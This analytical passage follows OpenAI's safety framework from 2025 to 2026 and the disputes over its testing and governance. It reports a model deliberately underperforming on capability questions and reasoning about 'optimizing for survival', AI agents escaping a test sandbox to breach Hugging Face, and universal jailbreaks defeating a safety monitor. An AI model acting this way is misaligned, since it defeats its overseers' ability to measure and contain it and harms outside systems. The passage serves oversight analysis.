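On 16 April, the day after OpenAI published the revision, Adler proposed in his newsletter a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a company that tests carefully risks falling behind one that rushes, or at least fears it will. If every developer had to wait, he argued, a careful one could take its time without being at a disadvantage. He called the idea "far from a panacea" and was open to better ones. He wanted minimum standards for safety testing, covering the time, staff and computing power that companies devote to it, the threats they test for and the methods they use.

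Adler's *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025), published two weeks later, argues more broadly against relying on companies to compete to be the safest, a hope associated with Anthropic. Adler grants that competition fixes some problems, especially those that annoy customers. But he points out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, and that pressure to be safer does not guarantee that everyone will act safely. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that a company that is losing may take bigger risks to catch up. He therefore wanted minimum practices for everyone, in place of voluntary commitments that companies often break without saying so.

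A waiting period would remove one excuse for skipping tests of fine-tuned models, but it would not by itself bring them back, since a company could spend the time on its standard tests. The period would also have to bind every serious competitor. Otherwise, careful companies would still be at a competitive disadvantage.

The idea has since gained some official support. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and test methods, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. But in July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described evaluators as still under pressure from the pace of development and the cost of computing.

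### Who has the last word

Critics and supporters agree on some of the revision's merits. Goldman and Kahn reported that several experts praised its clearer risk categories. Mowshowitz thinks the new version is "on net like a step backwards" but credits OpenAI with stating its intentions plainly. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology found it useful that companies share their thinking, but said it would be troubling if they deprioritised risks just as their models approached them.

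No one disputes that OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, is in charge. It appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group and makes every final decision on a release. It can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Stein-Perlman does not expect any of these bodies to object successfully, and Mowshowitz reads the arrangement as "Sam Altman's call". He notes that the 2023 version had the same rule.

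Leadership also decides on changes to the framework, after hearing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. OpenAI promises to review the text at least once a year, but it does not promise to give notice of a change or to wait before applying it, so leadership could rewrite a rule that blocked a launch and then go ahead with the launch.

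## Whether OpenAI and other labs have kept to their frameworks since

On 14 April 2025, the day before it published the new framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It said GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. In February, OpenAI had launched its deep research tool about three weeks before publishing the tool's system card. Adler pointed out that system cards were voluntary, so each company could decide whether and when to publish one.

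The 2025 framework left OpenAI much of that freedom. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model is beyond High, it also promises to describe the safeguards. But these promises cover only "major deployments", set no deadline and allow redactions. If OpenAI considers a release minor, it doesn't have to publish anything, and outsiders then have no test results they could use to dispute that label.

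### Fine-tuned tests after the revision

OpenAI applied its narrower rule on fine-tuning in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Before the release, it ran the kind of test Adler had asked for, using copies of the model fine-tuned for biology and for hacking. These copies still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and the company concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High either.

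OpenAI seems to treat closed models differently. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), on a coding model released that February, describes several ways of drawing out the model's abilities but no test version trained for specific tasks. Irregular, an outside security lab, gave the model up to 1,000 turns per hacking challenge and restarted it when it stopped without a solution. When judging thresholds, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which is cautious but can't show what further training would add.

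OpenAI rounds its ratings up, which partly substitutes for testing fine-tuned copies of its models. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests and OpenAI could not rule out that level. It was already treating the model as High in biology, so a fine-tuned copy could have changed either rating only by reaching Critical. This works somewhat like the safety buffer Stein-Perlman wanted, though OpenAI doesn't say how large the buffer is.

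The gap is in AI self-improvement, where OpenAI said it could rule out High capability. It relied on two tests drawn from its own engineering work, but a careful tester would first have fine-tuned a copy of the model for such work. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities. It sometimes reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo's examples were biology and chemistry questions, not OpenAI's engineering tests, but they are a reason to be wary of low scores.

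The card shows OpenAI's new approach to testing safeguards more clearly. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the monitor that blocks dangerous requests, and found six universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that worked on every request in a set. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, that jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests.

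OpenAI released the model anyway. It judged the risk sufficiently minimized mainly because such jailbreaks would be hard to discover and because it could still detect the people who used them. Ten hours is not long for a skilled team, so that judgment has to depend mostly on the second reason. OpenAI promises in the framework to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but it published no pass mark for the jailbreak tests, so outsiders can see how the safeguards performed but not whether they passed.

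### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the framework with this release. The accusation was about misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, rather than misuse by customers. For models with High cybersecurity capability, the 2025 framework requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning use by OpenAI's own staff. A model that is good at hacking might get around the controls on it. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

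OpenAI answered in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy, according to proxy tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

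The words "in conjunction with" appear in the cybersecurity row of OpenAI's table, in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists the required safeguards does not include this condition. OpenAI's reading is possible, since safeguards exist to deal with the risk, and a reader could take the condition to apply to the safeguards too.

But it fits poorly with the rest of the framework. OpenAI lists five claims it can make in a Safeguards Report on misalignment. One is that the model lacks autonomy, which OpenAI says it could support with tests of long-range autonomy. So OpenAI was supposed to demonstrate a model's limitations in the report, not use them as a reason to skip it. In the card, OpenAI admits that it has no robust test of long-range autonomy. It also says its monitoring of internal use, which reviews activity after the fact, would not be adequate for such a report.

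The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy was mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's tests of planning multi-stage attacks. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI itself wrote that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because its less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

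Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Ten months before the dispute, Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the safeguards. His "probably" slightly supports OpenAI's claim of ambiguity, but he read the text as the critics did, and the Midas Project has the better case on the wording.

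OpenAI disclosed its interpretation, which it had not done when it narrowed the fine-tuning promise. But it did so in a note near the end of the card, which it published with the model. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

### From promises to law

The accusation had legal weight because of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to AI developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Fortune (2026). They must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage to property. They must also follow the framework and not mislead the public about their compliance. Violations could cost a company millions of dollars.

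Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law sets a low bar because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. The California Attorney General's Office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating OpenAI.

The law also addresses Adler's complaint about disclosure. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If this rule had been in force in April 2025 and the fine-tuning change had counted as material, OpenAI would have had to explain it.

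On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties. OpenAI names this document, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California law. It also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI promises to record material changes and their justifications in a changelog within 30 days, and to draw up a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the EU code.

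This improves on the 2025 arrangements in some ways. OpenAI has to report on models that meet the legal definitions of a frontier model, so it can't exempt a model by not calling it one. Manipulation is back on the list of risks, although OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and has set no levels for it.

The new document doesn't mention fine-tuned test versions, so it leaves out the promise that Adler cared about. It also omits the misalignment requirement from the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and the rule on halting development at Critical. These rules exist only in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes practices that go beyond the law.

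OpenAI could probably drop any of them without publishing a justification, because its changelog promise covers only the legal document. A regulator might object that the two documents belong together, since OpenAI says they jointly describe its practices. But the split makes it harder to argue that breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework also breaks the law.

OpenAI lobbied against the California law in 2025 but said in August 2026 that the law should go further. One expert told Fortune that OpenAI may partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also protect its lead by hindering competitors.

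### The first model at the Critical level

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the text before any model reached the Critical level, but events in the summer of 2026 made that plan obsolete.

In July, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote in a multistate letter that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. It is unclear whether testing a fine-tuned copy would have given a better estimate.

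OpenAI may not have broken the framework here, because the misalignment rule applies to large-scale internal deployment and it is unclear whether it covers tests. But the incident came five months after OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need those safeguards, and it involved the danger they were meant to address.

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development that was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The framework actually requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

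OpenAI then partly halted development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it described a two-week pause in some training of models meant for release. Its largest planned training run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold, but some of Astra's training and testing continued under stricter security. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first.

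In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. By that standard, the duty to halt began on 7 August, and OpenAI did less than it had promised. A defender could date the duty from the formal rating, by which time OpenAI had described new requirements for isolation and monitoring, but that would depart from the February standard. OpenAI still held back its largest run and delayed a major product, which suggests that the framework, together with the shock of the Hugging Face breach, had some effect.

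The evidence that Astra was safe enough to release came mostly from OpenAI. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI devised the safeguards, chose what counted as sufficient and judged the results, all less than four weeks after its first warning about Astra.

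OpenAI also released Astra without first publishing a new framework. It had said on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no third version appears to have come out by early December. It is also somewhat unclear who was applying the existing framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

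OpenAI published a statement of its current safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. This partly provides the protection that the Midas Project said was missing in February. But OpenAI can withdraw a practice described in a statement more easily than a rule in its framework.

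Axios reported that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic had already rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of the Preparedness Framework, in February 2026. The new version dropped the promise to stop training whenever Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful competitors continued. It openly explained that it was dropping the promise, which is the kind of disclosure Adler had wanted from OpenAI.

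### Evaluators inside the labs

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

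These arrangements partly restore the independent checks that OpenAI promised in 2023 and dropped in 2025. Assessors inside a lab can compare what it reports with what it does, which Adler could not do from system cards. But OpenAI says the assessors cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Unless their agreed scope also includes its tests for dangerous capabilities, they may not find out whether OpenAI fine-tunes its closed models for those tests.
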